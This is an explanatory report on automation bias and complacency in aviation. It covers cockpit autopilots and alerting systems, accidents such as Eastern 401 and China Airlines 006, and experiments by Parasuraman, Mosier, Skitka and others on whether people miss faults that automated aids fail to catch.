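# Automation bias: its origins in aviation research and the effect of system complexity

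## What is automation bias, and what was automated in the cockpit?

Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a 1990s simulator experiment in which pilots flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false computer message reporting an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, and the same pilots later answered on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one.

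The experiment came from a research group led by two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined the term as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one usually works because the aids are usually right. A pilot who agrees with the message after checking the gauges has relied on the aid without bias, but one who skips the gauges has taken the shortcut, even if the fire turns out to be real. Experimenters cannot easily see whether someone has taken the shortcut, so most of the evidence consists of counts of the errors people make when the aid is wrong.

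The errors are of two kinds. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five of the group's studies, describes an omission error as a failure to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. For example, a crew makes an omission error if oil pressure falls, the alerting display shows no caution, and they miss the drop even though the gauge shows it. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction or warning although other available information contradicts it, as the pilots did with the false fire message. People can make a commission error because they never look at the other information, or because they look at it but give it too little weight. An error count alone does not distinguish between these causes.

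Automation complacency means checking an automated process too little. Researchers usually measure it by how many fewer faults people catch when supervising an automated process than when doing the same job by hand. A crew in cruise is complacent in this sense if they stop scanning the engine instruments because the autopilot is flying smoothly, and so notice a slow loss of thrust late. The same missed fault could also count as an omission error. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, found researchers still divided on whether the two are distinct, and some have doubted that complacency is a real psychological state. Keeping the terms separate is useful because the experiments differ. Researchers studying complacency test whether people catch fewer faults than under manual control, while those studying automation bias look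 for errors tied to a particular missing or wrong message.

Over-reliance covers both. It means depending on automation more than its performance warrants, so it can be judged only against the aid's reliability, the share of events the aid handles correctly. In one of Skitka's experiments, the aid failed to announce 6 out of 100 events, which made it 94% reliable at giving notice. Relying on such an aid is often sensible, and a single missed event does not prove that someone relied on it too much.

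### The equipment

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses a turn as an example. When the pilot selects a heading of 270°, due west, the system uses the current heading and bank angle to calculate the direction and size of the turn, then picks a suitable bank, usually 30° or less. Electrically driven devices called servos then move the control surfaces. In many aircraft, a separate component called the flight director does the calculations. It can also display the result as V-shaped bars on the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows pitch and bank, and the pilot can follow the bars by hand with the autopilot off.

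An autopilot's behaviour depends on its mode, the task it is currently set to perform. In heading mode it keeps flying the selected heading, regardless of the route the crew have stored in the navigation computer. The pilot therefore has to know which mode is active as well as whether the autopilot is on.

Autopilots are much older than the research on automation bias. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) traces civil aircraft equipment by generation, beginning with the Winnie Mae, which Wiley Post flew around the world in 1933 with an autopilot that worked on all three axes of motion.

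An autothrottle does a similar job for engine power, adjusting thrust to hold a chosen speed. But when an engine slowly weakens, it advances the throttles to compensate, so the speed stays the same and the crew lose one of the more obvious symptoms of the fault.

The crew enter the route into a computer called the flight management system. In *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, a NASA review of lessons from airliner automation for spacecraft designers, Rudisill describes how the system joined previously separate equipment: a navigation database, sensors that track the aircraft's position, performance calculations such as fuel use, and the autopilot. Once the route is programmed, the aircraft can follow it from take-off to landing. Mosier places the system in the third generation of jet airliners, which includes the Boeing 757, 767 and 747-400.

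The false fire message came from a separate system, the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), which displays engine readings and shows a written message when it detects something abnormal. EICAS does not fly the aircraft, and neither do electronic checklists, which show the steps of a procedure on a screen instead of a paper card. Some electronic checklists also automatically detect the state of the aircraft's systems.

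A glass cockpit is a flight deck in which computer screens and a flight management system replace most separate dials. The screens are easier to read than the dials and can combine many readings into one picture, such as a moving map. But Mosier points out that decision aids often present only processed data that designers considered necessary, which gives the pilot a surface view of what the systems are doing. The computer's interpretation of events is prominent, and the raw data that might contradict it may be hard to find.

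### From flying to supervising

Early pilots judged height, distance and weather mostly by eye. Mosier mentions airmail pilots who followed railway tracks, using a single landing light slanted downward to see the rails at night. Pilots gradually came to rely on instruments instead of the view outside, which let them fly in cloud and darkness, and automation then took over much of the handling. A pilot in a glass cockpit may spend relatively little time looking out the window or moving the controls. Rudisill describes the pilot's role as changing from "direct controller" to "system monitor", and notes that the lower workload let airlines reduce the crew from three to two.

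According to the FAA chapter, a pilot supervising the autopilot still has to confirm that the intended mode has engaged, that the aircraft is following the desired track and that the autopilot is taking guidance from the right navigation source, and has to stay ready to fly by hand. In cloud, the pilot cannot make these checks by looking outside and must instead compare the displays with one another and with what they should show at that stage of the flight. Mosier calls this a search for coherence. A pilot who treats a single message as conclusive skips this comparison.

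### Autopilots and the early experiments

Writers outside aviation often describe this research as being about autopilots. *Black Box Warning*, a medical article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, is typical. It says that "autopiloting systems" have failed to eliminate crashes partly because of human complacency, and in the same sentence cites Skitka and colleagues on the effects of automated cues.

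In Skitka's best-known experiment, eighty students steered by hand, without an autopilot. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their own aircraft aligned with a moving target, and this took more of their attention than anything else. They also pressed one button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another whenever a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of the students had an "automated monitoring aid", which was not connected to the steering. It displayed messages in one corner of the screen announcing these events and recommending a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

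In most of the other early experiments, too, the automation detected, reported or recommended, and a person did the rest. The engine-fire study tested a false warning on an alerting display. Another compared crews who had paper checklists with crews who had electronic, self-sensing ones. In others, people supervised a simulated engine monitor while doing a separate task by hand.

The autopilot appears mainly in accident reports. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine during automated flight. According to Rudisill, the automation compensated until it reached the limits of its control, and then the aircraft went into a dive, from which the pilot eventually recovered. This resembles complacency or an omission error, but an accident has no comparison group, so nobody can say how soon the same crew would have noticed the failure while flying by hand.

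The crash at Nagoya in April 1994, which killed 264 people, fits the idea of automation bias less well, because the crew were opposing the autopilot rather than deferring to it. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) opens with the crash and names conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot as a contributing factor. The crew had accidentally switched on the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from a landing. They pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot trimmed it up, and the aircraft stalled. They may have believed that they had already disconnected the autopilot.

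Some experiments have compared manual and automated flight directly. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 airline pilots noticed a gradual engine failure or a build-up of ice sooner when flying by hand. The pilots flew a moving simulator that behaved like a Piper Seneca, a light twin-engined aircraft. The findings that gave automation bias its name, however, came from studies of aids that give advice rather than fly the aircraft.

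When an aid gives advice, a person still has to act, so bad advice can lead to a commission error. An autopilot acts by itself, and the typical human error is noticing a problem too late. Evidence about people obeying false warnings therefore does not necessarily apply to people supervising an autopilot, or vice versa.

### Four meanings of "more complex"

The claim that over-reliance grows as systems become more complex is hard to test as stated, because "complex" can refer to the person's workload, the effort of checking, the share of the work the machine does, or the machine itself.

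Workload increases when a crew has more tasks to do at once. For example, when a controller changes the runway late in an approach, the crew have to reprogram the flight computer while they descend and talk on the radio. A single task can also be harder in itself. Task complexity is the number of pieces of information a person must combine to do a task. Responding to a gauge in its red zone takes one reading, whereas choosing an airport for an emergency landing means combining weather, fuel, runway length and the condition of the aircraft.

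Verification complexity is the mental work it takes to check whether the automation is right, and it can be low even when the workload is high. Skitka's students were busy, but they could check a message about a gauge by glancing at the gauge. A pilot checking the flight management system's choice of the most fuel-efficient route would have to redo a long calculation, even on a quiet flight. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking, typically in diagnostic tasks where checking the aid was difficult. The prevailing view among human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, had been that it arises only when people do several tasks at once. The evidence from single tasks is only suggestive, because few of the studies reported whether the effect was statistically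 significant against a control condition.

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, with the flight director alone, the computer calculates a turn and the pilot performs it. When the autopilot is on, servos perform the same turn, so the machine does one more stage of the task.

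System complexity is how many modes, parts and hidden dependencies the machinery has, and how hard its behaviour is to predict. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountainous terrain near Strasbourg. According to the account that Mosier quotes, the pilots probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3°, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the setting "–33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. Rudisill estimates that the intended angle would have produced a descent of about 1,000 feet per minute. The cockpit looked much the same in either mode. Mosier uses the researcher David Woods's phrase "apparent simplicity, real complexity" to describe such designs.

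Even Strasbourg is not a pure example, since late instructions from air traffic control had also overloaded the crew, according to Rudisill. Aircraft in service nearly always mix the four. The move from dials to glass cockpits automated more tasks, added more modes, and reduced the crew's workload in cruise while often increasing it during approach and landing. If pilots of newer aircraft rely on automation too much, a comparison with older aircraft cannot show which of these changes is responsible. An experiment can isolate one change, but its result applies only to that change. For example, a finding that busy people miss more faults does not establish that extra autopilot modes would have the same effect. The evidence for each meaning therefore has to be considered separately.

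## Why did aviation researchers suspect that pilots relied too much on automation?

Aviation researchers began to suspect that pilots relied too much on automation about twenty years before experiments confirmed it. Their evidence came from accident investigations, incident reports from pilots and controllers, and surveys of pilots' opinions. They relied heavily on two accidents, in 1972 and 1985.

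### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 from New York was about to land at Miami when the green light for its nose landing gear failed to come on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident agency, reconstructed the next eight minutes in its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

The crew broke off the approach and climbed to 2,000 feet. At 23:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then pulled out the light's lens assembly and jammed it while trying to put it back. A minute later the captain sent the second officer to the electronics bay under the cockpit to look at the gear directly. At about that time the aircraft dipped 100 feet before a small nose-up correction stopped it.

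The NTSB suggested that the captain had pushed on the control wheel while turning to speak to the second officer. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of the two autopilots was on, would turn off the function that held the altitude. The autopilot would stay on in a mode called control wheel steering, which kept the nose at a constant angle but did not hold the altitude. The only signs of the change would be one light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from the pilots' panels.

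Two minutes later the pilots eased the throttles back, probably because the speed had crept up. With altitude hold off, the aircraft began to sink. At 23:40:38 a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude, but nobody commented. A controller saw a radar reading of 900 feet, though such readings were sometimes wrong for a few seconds, and asked how things were coming along. The crew replied only that they would like to turn back. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds later the aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people aboard. The only fault investigators found in the aircraft was two burnt-out bulbs in the gear light.

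The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes of the flight, while the landing gear distracted them. It mentioned automation only in its analysis, where it wrote that crews rely more on automatic equipment as it becomes more reliable, and that they supervise the flight less when something more pressing comes up, "because of the overreliance on such automatic equipment". Pilots had testified that they depended on the autopilot more than its designers had anticipated, particularly in cruise.

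That is a reasonable reading, but the same report also supports another, in which the crew misunderstood what the autopilot was doing without being careless about it. Eastern's procedures did not allow pilots to use control wheel steering, so they had little experience of it, and the NTSB found that this crew did not know how light a touch would change the aircraft's attitude. The autopilot also made the distraction possible, since a first officer flying by hand could not have spent several minutes on a lens.

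### China Airlines 006

The autopilot contributed more directly to the China Airlines dive of 19 February 1985, because it masked the problem. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the aircraft was at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours after leaving Taipei, when it entered light turbulence and the automatic system began moving the throttles. At about 10:11 Pacific time, the outermost engine on the right failed to speed up with the other three. A minute and a half later, it lost power completely.

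An aircraft in this state swings and rolls towards the dead engine. The captain's training manual prescribed disengaging the autopilot while using the rudder to stop the swing, but the captain left the autopilot on. The autopilot could not control the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left, until it reached its limit at about 22 degrees.

Little of this showed on the instruments. The attitude indicator showed the wings level or nearly level, and the heading changed by only about four degrees in three minutes. The clearest sign was the position of the control wheel, which the captain was not holding and which pilots did not normally include in their scan. The captain was watching the falling airspeed, and at about 10:14:30 switched off the mode that was holding the altitude, in order to descend and regain speed. The aircraft was already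 rolling through 20 degrees to the right. Twenty seconds later, with the bank past 45 degrees, the captain disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster, and the aircraft went over into a dive. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985* lists peak forces of 4.8 and 5.1 times gravity. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud. Two of the 274 people aboard had serious injuries.

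This time the NTSB named "over-reliance on the autopilot" as a contributing cause. The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than it was for the Eastern crew, because the flight recorder shows that the autopilot stayed engaged for 3 minutes 40 seconds after the engine trouble began, contrary to the captain's training. But it was 02:14 in Taipei, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime. The NTSB considered fatigue but set it aside because the captain was alert to the situation as it developed. That reason seems weak, since the captain was alert to the airspeed but missed the bank angle on the instrument next to it, as a tired pilot also might.

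The investigators thought they were seeing a pattern, and cited two earlier accidents in which DC-10s ran off the end of the runway. In both, the crew kept using the automatic speed control while it flew the plane well above the approach speed they had calculated. Those crews had a number in front of them that contradicted what the automation was doing, so their mistakes look more like commission errors than a failure to monitor.

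### From accidents to a research question

In April 1976 NASA opened a confidential system through which anyone in aviation could report a hazard. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) counted 1,464 reports from the system's first three months, about three-fifths of them from pilots and other aircrew. They singled out automation as a source of human problems that "may not be fully understood" and promised to study it.

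Their examples covered both too much trust in machines and too little. In one, the radar display at Miami's control centre failed for five minutes but still looked normal, a fault that can lead to over-reliance. In another, an airline pilot landing at San Francisco continued despite a "Pull Up" alarm from the ground proximity warning system. The pilot complained that the alarm was too loud for the crew to hear one another, and that so many things could set it off that pilots no longer pulled up at once.

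Later papers often cite this report for NASA's definition of complacency, which is self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. The definition actually comes from the manual that the reporting system's analysts used to sort incidents into categories, and does not appear in the report. The difference matters a little because a category for sorting reports does not have to be as rigorous as a scientific concept. An analyst could tick "complacency" without testing what the crew had assumed.

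The psychologist Earl Wiener and the NASA engineer Renwick Curry turned these worries into testable questions. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) suggested that cockpit automation might already have gone beyond the best level. But they also credited the ground proximity warning system with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into terrain, despite its false alarms. Their cases included problems both when crews followed warnings and when they ignored them. One crew abandoned a take-off at Denver because of a false stall warning, although the airspeed was normal, and overran the runway. Another ignored three ground proximity alerts and landed 61 knots too fast.

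The researchers' evidence that automation made pilots lastingly complacent was a letter from an airline's flight training manager. The manager wrote that good first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011 showed "inactivity or complacency" when they went back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, and that the airline had doubled their en-route training time. The manager was in a good position to notice a change, but these pilots were also switching to a less familiar aircraft and taking on a new job, and either could make someone look passive.

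Wiener and Curry asked whether a person who monitors an automatic system detects failures better or worse than one who controls the process by hand. Later experimenters designed their studies around that comparison. Wiener and Curry also predicted that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous, since people stay alert when equipment is very unreliable and seldom need to step in when it is very reliable.

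One of Wiener and Curry's questions was an early version of the claim that complexity makes over-reliance worse. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and cautions and the 747 had 455, and the industry wanted "smart" alerting systems that would suppress false alarms and rank the rest by importance. Wiener and Curry expected the logic of these systems to be exceedingly complicated. They asked whether it would be too complex for crews to check, leading crews to over-rely on the systems. This is a concern about what this report calls verification complexity, and they offered no data on it.

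The best-known statement of this worry is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who had studied the operators of industrial processes. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators no longer practise the skill but have to take over when conditions are worst. Until then, they have to watch for rare faults, which people do badly for long stretches. If a computer makes better decisions than a person because it weighs more information, and does so faster, operators cannot verify those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. The argument implies that even conscientious operators have to rely on automation to some extent, but Bainbridge did not measure how often operators fail.

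In a 1981 paper, Wiener asked whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety. More than half of the 100 experienced airline captains surveyed in the paper named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. The survey shows that the belief was common among pilots, but it is weak evidence that the belief was true, since the captains had read the same accident reports as everyone else. Wiener called for experiments to test it. Later in the decade, Wiener argued that the traditional advice to have humans monitor automatic devices needed rethinking, and that pilots should have a more active role in control.

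Glass cockpits added to the concern. In a 1989 NASA study based on questionnaires and interviews with Boeing 757 crews, Wiener found that many pilots liked the aircraft but were still surprised by what its automation did. He also described automation that reduced the crew's workload when they had little to do and increased it when they were busiest. Surprise is different from excessive trust, but a pilot who cannot predict the automation will also find it harder to notice when it goes wrong. In *Communications and Decision Making In The Glass Cockpit*, Lee (1989), an official at Australia's air-safety investigation bureau, was more alarmed. Lee described a Boeing 747 whose crew did not notice a gradual loss of cabin pressure over 40 minutes, even though the instruments displayed it correctly. Lee feared that the next generation of aircraft would make such lapses more likely, although the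 747 in the example belonged to the generation before.

### What incident reports can establish

By the early 1990s NASA had a large collection of incident reports and had begun following up with the people who wrote them. Flight Safety Foundation (1991) described its follow-up questions to pilots of advanced aircraft, which covered complacency among other topics. Mosier, Skitka and Korte analysed incident reports in 1994, before their own experiments. Of the incidents in which over-reliance on automation was suspected, 77% involved a probable failure of vigilance, and most of these happened during cruise.

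The 77% figure covers only incidents that the analysts had chosen because they already looked like over-reliance. A missed instrument reading is one of the main things that makes an incident look that way, so the selection produced some of the result. The figure is not the share of all incidents on automated aircraft that came from poor monitoring, or the share of the time that pilots failed to monitor.

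The reports also leave out uneventful flights. Suppose that autopilots fly 95% of all cruise hours, and that 90% of the altitude deviations that crews miss in cruise happen with the autopilot on. Most of the reported misses would then involve the autopilot, although crews using it would be missing about half as many deviations per hour as crews flying by hand. Real figures might point the other way, but nobody can tell from the reports alone. The China Airlines aircraft had lost thrust in the same engine on two flights in the days before the accident. Both times the crew dealt with it and flew on to their destination, and those flights are known only because of the accident that followed.

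Voluntary reporting distorts the sample further. Pilots report events that they noticed, that interested them or for which they want protection from punishment. A crew that never discovered it had relied on a wrong display cannot report the error. Reports about automation may also become more common because researchers and airlines have started talking about it.

Hindsight affects the coding as well. An analyst who knows how a flight ended can nearly always find a check that would have prevented the outcome. On Eastern 401, the altimeters, the vertical speed indicators and the chime all indicated the descent, but to the crew these were a few signals among many, and the landing gear seemed to be the emergency. Incident reports are still good evidence that a kind of failure can happen in real operations, and they gave experimenters realistic faults to simulate, but they are poor evidence of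 how often the failure happens or whether automation makes it more frequent.

### The dispute over "complacency"

Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic objection in two papers, one by Dekker and Woods in 2002 and *Human Factors and Folk Models* by Dekker and Hollnagel in 2004. They argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday idea that seems to explain what happened but only relabels it. For example, an investigator might say that a crew missed a descent because they were complacent, then cite the missed descent as evidence of their complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel added that such ideas are hard to disprove and that people apply them too broadly.

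Critics of the term "complacency" can point to its broad older definitions. In one, which Aerossurance's *Complacency* reproduces with a reference to Wiener's 1981 paper, complacency comes from experience, training and knowledge, and leads crews to rush checklists, monitor poorly, take shortcuts and use bad judgement. Almost any error by an experienced crew would fit this definition. The objection persists, and SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an entry in an online aviation-safety reference work, includes the critics' view that the word creates an illusion of understanding.

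Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They defended the three concepts in the title, of which trust is the closest to complacency. They mainly argued that researchers can measure them separately from performance, using behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and that many experiments had done so.

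For experiments, the reply largely answers the charge that nobody could prove the idea wrong. The idea predicts that people catch fewer faults under automation than by hand, and that prediction failed in a 1989 experiment, four years before the first study to find the effect. But a lower detection rate does not show why people miss faults, because it could come from misplaced trust, boredom or a sensible decision to look elsewhere.

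Accident investigators lack a manual comparison, and they usually have no measure of the crew's trust taken before the outcome was known. The flight recorder can provide some of the missing evidence. The China Airlines captain kept the autopilot on for longer than the training manual allowed, and that would have been true even if the captain had noticed the roll in time. The finding of over-reliance therefore rests on more than the dive, though it is still weak evidence of the captain's state of mind. There is no comparable evidence for Eastern 401. The crew engaged the autopilot at a safe altitude so that they could deal with a problem, which is an ordinary use of it, and the main reason for thinking that they relied on it too much is that nobody was watching the altimeter.

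## Do people miss faults under automation that they would catch by hand?

In laboratory experiments, people who supervise an automated task while doing other work often miss faults they could have caught by hand, but they miss few when supervising is their only task. The best-known early experiment tested only people who had no other task, and it found almost no effect.

### An air traffic experiment

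Thackray and Touchstone expected automation to make people less alert (*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 1989). They worked at the FAA's medical research institute, and the FAA was planning software to warn controllers about possible collisions. Forty students each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen showed sixteen aircraft on two flight paths, each labeled with its altitude and speed, and the students looked for two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. These pairs were hard to spot because the only sign was the matching altitude on their labels. Each pair stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds.

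Half of the students had a computer aid that announced the pairs in a corner of the screen. About 24 pairs appeared in a session, and the aid missed two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end, so it was about 92% reliable. The 20 students with the aid faced two missed conflicts each and caught 35 of the 40. The students without the aid caught 36 of 40.

Students with the aid did respond more slowly at first, taking 28.2 seconds on average to notice the first conflict it missed, compared with 14.1 seconds for unaided students. The gap had nearly closed by the end of the session, at 26.0 against 23.9 seconds, but mostly because the unaided students had slowed down. The 90-second limit was also generous. If the conflicts had lasted only 20 or 25 seconds, the aided students would probably have missed noticeably more of the early ones. The experiment is good evidence against a large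 drop in detection on this task, but it does not show that the aid had no effect on how people watched the screen.

The students also had little reason to look away. Their only other target was a label with three Xs in place of the altitude, which they could find in the same scan of the screen. Thackray and Touchstone had told the aided group that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and thought this might have kept the group motivated. The two groups rated their effort about equally.

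*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) reports that later researchers blamed the missing effect on the single task and the short session. Session length is not a convincing reason, since the same researchers then found complacency after about 20 minutes, in sessions that also added up to two hours.

### Three tasks at once

Those researchers were Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America in Washington, and his colleagues Molloy and Singh. Their 1993 paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had earlier described the main experiment's method in detail.

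Twenty-four adults worked on a desktop flight simulation with three tasks in separate windows. In one, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In another, they kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off. The pumps had different flow rates and sometimes stopped working. The third had four gauges for temperature and pressure, whose pointers normally wobbled around the middle of the scale. A fault shifted a pointer's average position up or down.

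A computer monitored the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press a key.

For half of the participants, the computer consistently caught either 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block (87.5%) or 9 of them (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer was handling the gauges. They added that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. The computer detected no faults in the last 20 minutes.

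People caught 33% of the faults their computer missed when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability varied. The gap widened over the session. When the computer shut down, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group. It also did not steer or manage fuel any better, so neglecting the gauges brought no measurable benefit on those tasks.

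In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught close to 100% of the computer's failures, whether its reliability was constant or varied. So the faults were easy enough to see, and people missed them in the first experiment because their attention was elsewhere, as the Eastern 401 crew's was. However, the second experiment removed both the other tasks and the instruction to put those tasks first, so it cannot separate their effects.

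That instruction also complicates the comparison with working by hand. Everyone began with ten minutes of manual practice, in which both groups caught a similar, high share of the faults. But during practice the experimenters had asked for equal attention to all three tasks, so some of the later drop could be due to people following instructions. The instruction cannot explain the gap between 33% and 82%, since both groups received it. The main experiment therefore provides evidence that the pattern of a machine's failures affects how well people supervise it, but weaker evidence that automation by itself makes people miss faults.

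### Why constant reliability might matter

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the gap from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer. She used the term "premature cognitive commitment" for an attitude that people form when they first encounter something and do not reconsider, because each later encounter seems to confirm it. Routine, repetition and very high or low workload all encourage it. People have no reason to revise their first impression of a computer that performs the same way every ten minutes, but they have to keep an open mind about one that performs well and then badly.

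The experiment rules out fairly well the simpler explanation that people catch more failures when they have more of them to practise on. The less reliable of the two constant computers left seven faults in every block for the person to catch, more than the varying computer did on average, and people still missed most of them.

The effect was large enough that a person and the less reliable computer together caught more faults than a person and the more reliable one. Taking the averages at face value, a person and a computer with a constant 87.5% reliability caught about 92% of all faults. A person and the computer with varying reliability caught about 95%, although that computer caught only 72% by itself.

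It is less clear whether Langer's idea is the right explanation. People whose computer missed seven of 16 faults in block after block did about as badly as those with the better computer, though they can hardly have believed that theirs worked well. Langer's account is consistent with this, because people can stop thinking about a machine without having a high opinion of it. But the experimenters inferred the attitude from the missed faults and did not measure it separately, which is the circularity that Dekker and Hollnagel criticized. Another possible explanation is that a sudden run of failures after ten quiet minutes draws people's attention back to the gauges.

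### Reliability, position and practice

Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised that the two constant-reliability computers produced similar results, but this may be due to the small sample, as each schedule had only about six people. Later studies found that the level of reliability does matter. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 1993 follow-up by May and colleagues, in which people caught more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable. Even at low reliability, they caught fewer failures than people working by hand.

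Singh, Tiwari and Singh ran a larger experiment at Banaras Hindu University in India, testing 120 non-pilots with automation of low, moderate and high reliability. They found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. People in that condition also rated their mental workload lower after the sessions than before, which fits the idea that they had left the computer to monitor the gauges.

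In *Separation Management*, written for the FAA, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined 12 studies of imperfect aids and estimated that an aid has to be right about 65% of the time before people do better with it than without it. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. An aid that is right 56% of the time may well be worse than none, so the results at 87.5% are a more useful guide to real cockpits.

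Another possible explanation was that the gauges were off to one side of the screen, away from the joystick task. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in 1997 by moving the gauges to the centre. Prinzel reports that people still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant at 87.5%, and did better when it varied. The position of the gauges therefore does not fully explain the missed faults. The experiment does not establish whether people looked at the gauges but failed to take in what they saw, which later researchers studied with eye-tracking.

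Simple practice cannot overcome complacency either, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In the 1993 experiment, people with a computer of constant reliability had well over an hour to notice that they were missing faults, but their detection stayed low until the computer shut down. They may never have noticed, because the system corrected any fault they hadn't caught within ten seconds, without any alert. An airline pilot who misses a real fault usually finds out eventually, so this kind of practice gives people less to learn from than real flying would.

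People also differ in how prone they are to complacency. Prinzel found that confidence in one's own ability to monitor reduced the potential for complacency but also limited the strategies people used to manage their workload. A confident person may keep checking the automation when it would be better to hand it some of the work.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Most of these participants had no relevant professional skill, but studies have also found complacency in pilots, who learn to scan their instruments in a fixed pattern. Singh and colleagues found it in 1998 when they tested pilots on a similar multi-task simulation. In 2001 Galster and Parasuraman found that private and other general-aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments caught fewer engine faults with an automated engine-monitoring system than when they monitored the engine themselves.

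The 2001 result is more persuasive because the pilots' task was closer to flying. A desktop task with a joystick and four unfamiliar gauges may not trigger a pilot's trained scan, so poor performance on it is weak evidence of how the same pilot would behave in a cockpit. Neither experiment shows that expertise is useless, since pilots could catch many more faults than students in both conditions and still catch fewer with automation than without it.

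Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight. Under this proposed system, pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and are mainly responsible for staying clear of other aircraft. An aid warned the controllers about possible conflicts. When it was reliable, they performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better by hand than with the aid.

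This study made the same comparison as Thackray and Touchstone had 16 years earlier, but with professionals and a fuller job, and found the opposite. However, the controllers were working under rules they did not use in their daily work, which let pilots change course without asking. Under those rules, a controller cannot plan as far ahead and has more reason to depend on a computer's predictions, so the result might be weaker in an ordinary control room. The reliable aid also helped the controllers, so the losses have to be weighed against better performance when the aid is right.

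### Failure rates in the laboratory and in service

Even the more reliable computer in the 1993 experiment missed one fault in eight, or about two every ten minutes. Certified aircraft equipment fails far less often, and a pilot may go years without seeing a particular warning system miss something. Critics can fairly say that nobody would keep using a cockpit system as unreliable as the ones in these experiments.

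The laboratory figures probably overstate how likely a person is to catch any one failure, because participants saw the computer fail repeatedly, which should have kept them suspicious. A crew whose equipment has never failed has had no such reminders. A 1996 experiment with a single failure also suggests this, since many participants missed it.

The laboratory figures are too high, however, as estimates of how often faults get past both the machine and the person. If a computer misses 12.5% of faults and the person catches a third of those, about 8% of all faults go unnoticed. If a real system misses one fault in 1,000 and the crew catch none of those, only 0.1% go unnoticed, even though the crew's supervision is useless. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could limit safety after a total failure even when the automation is between 99% and 100% reliable. That is plausible,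 but they did not test it.

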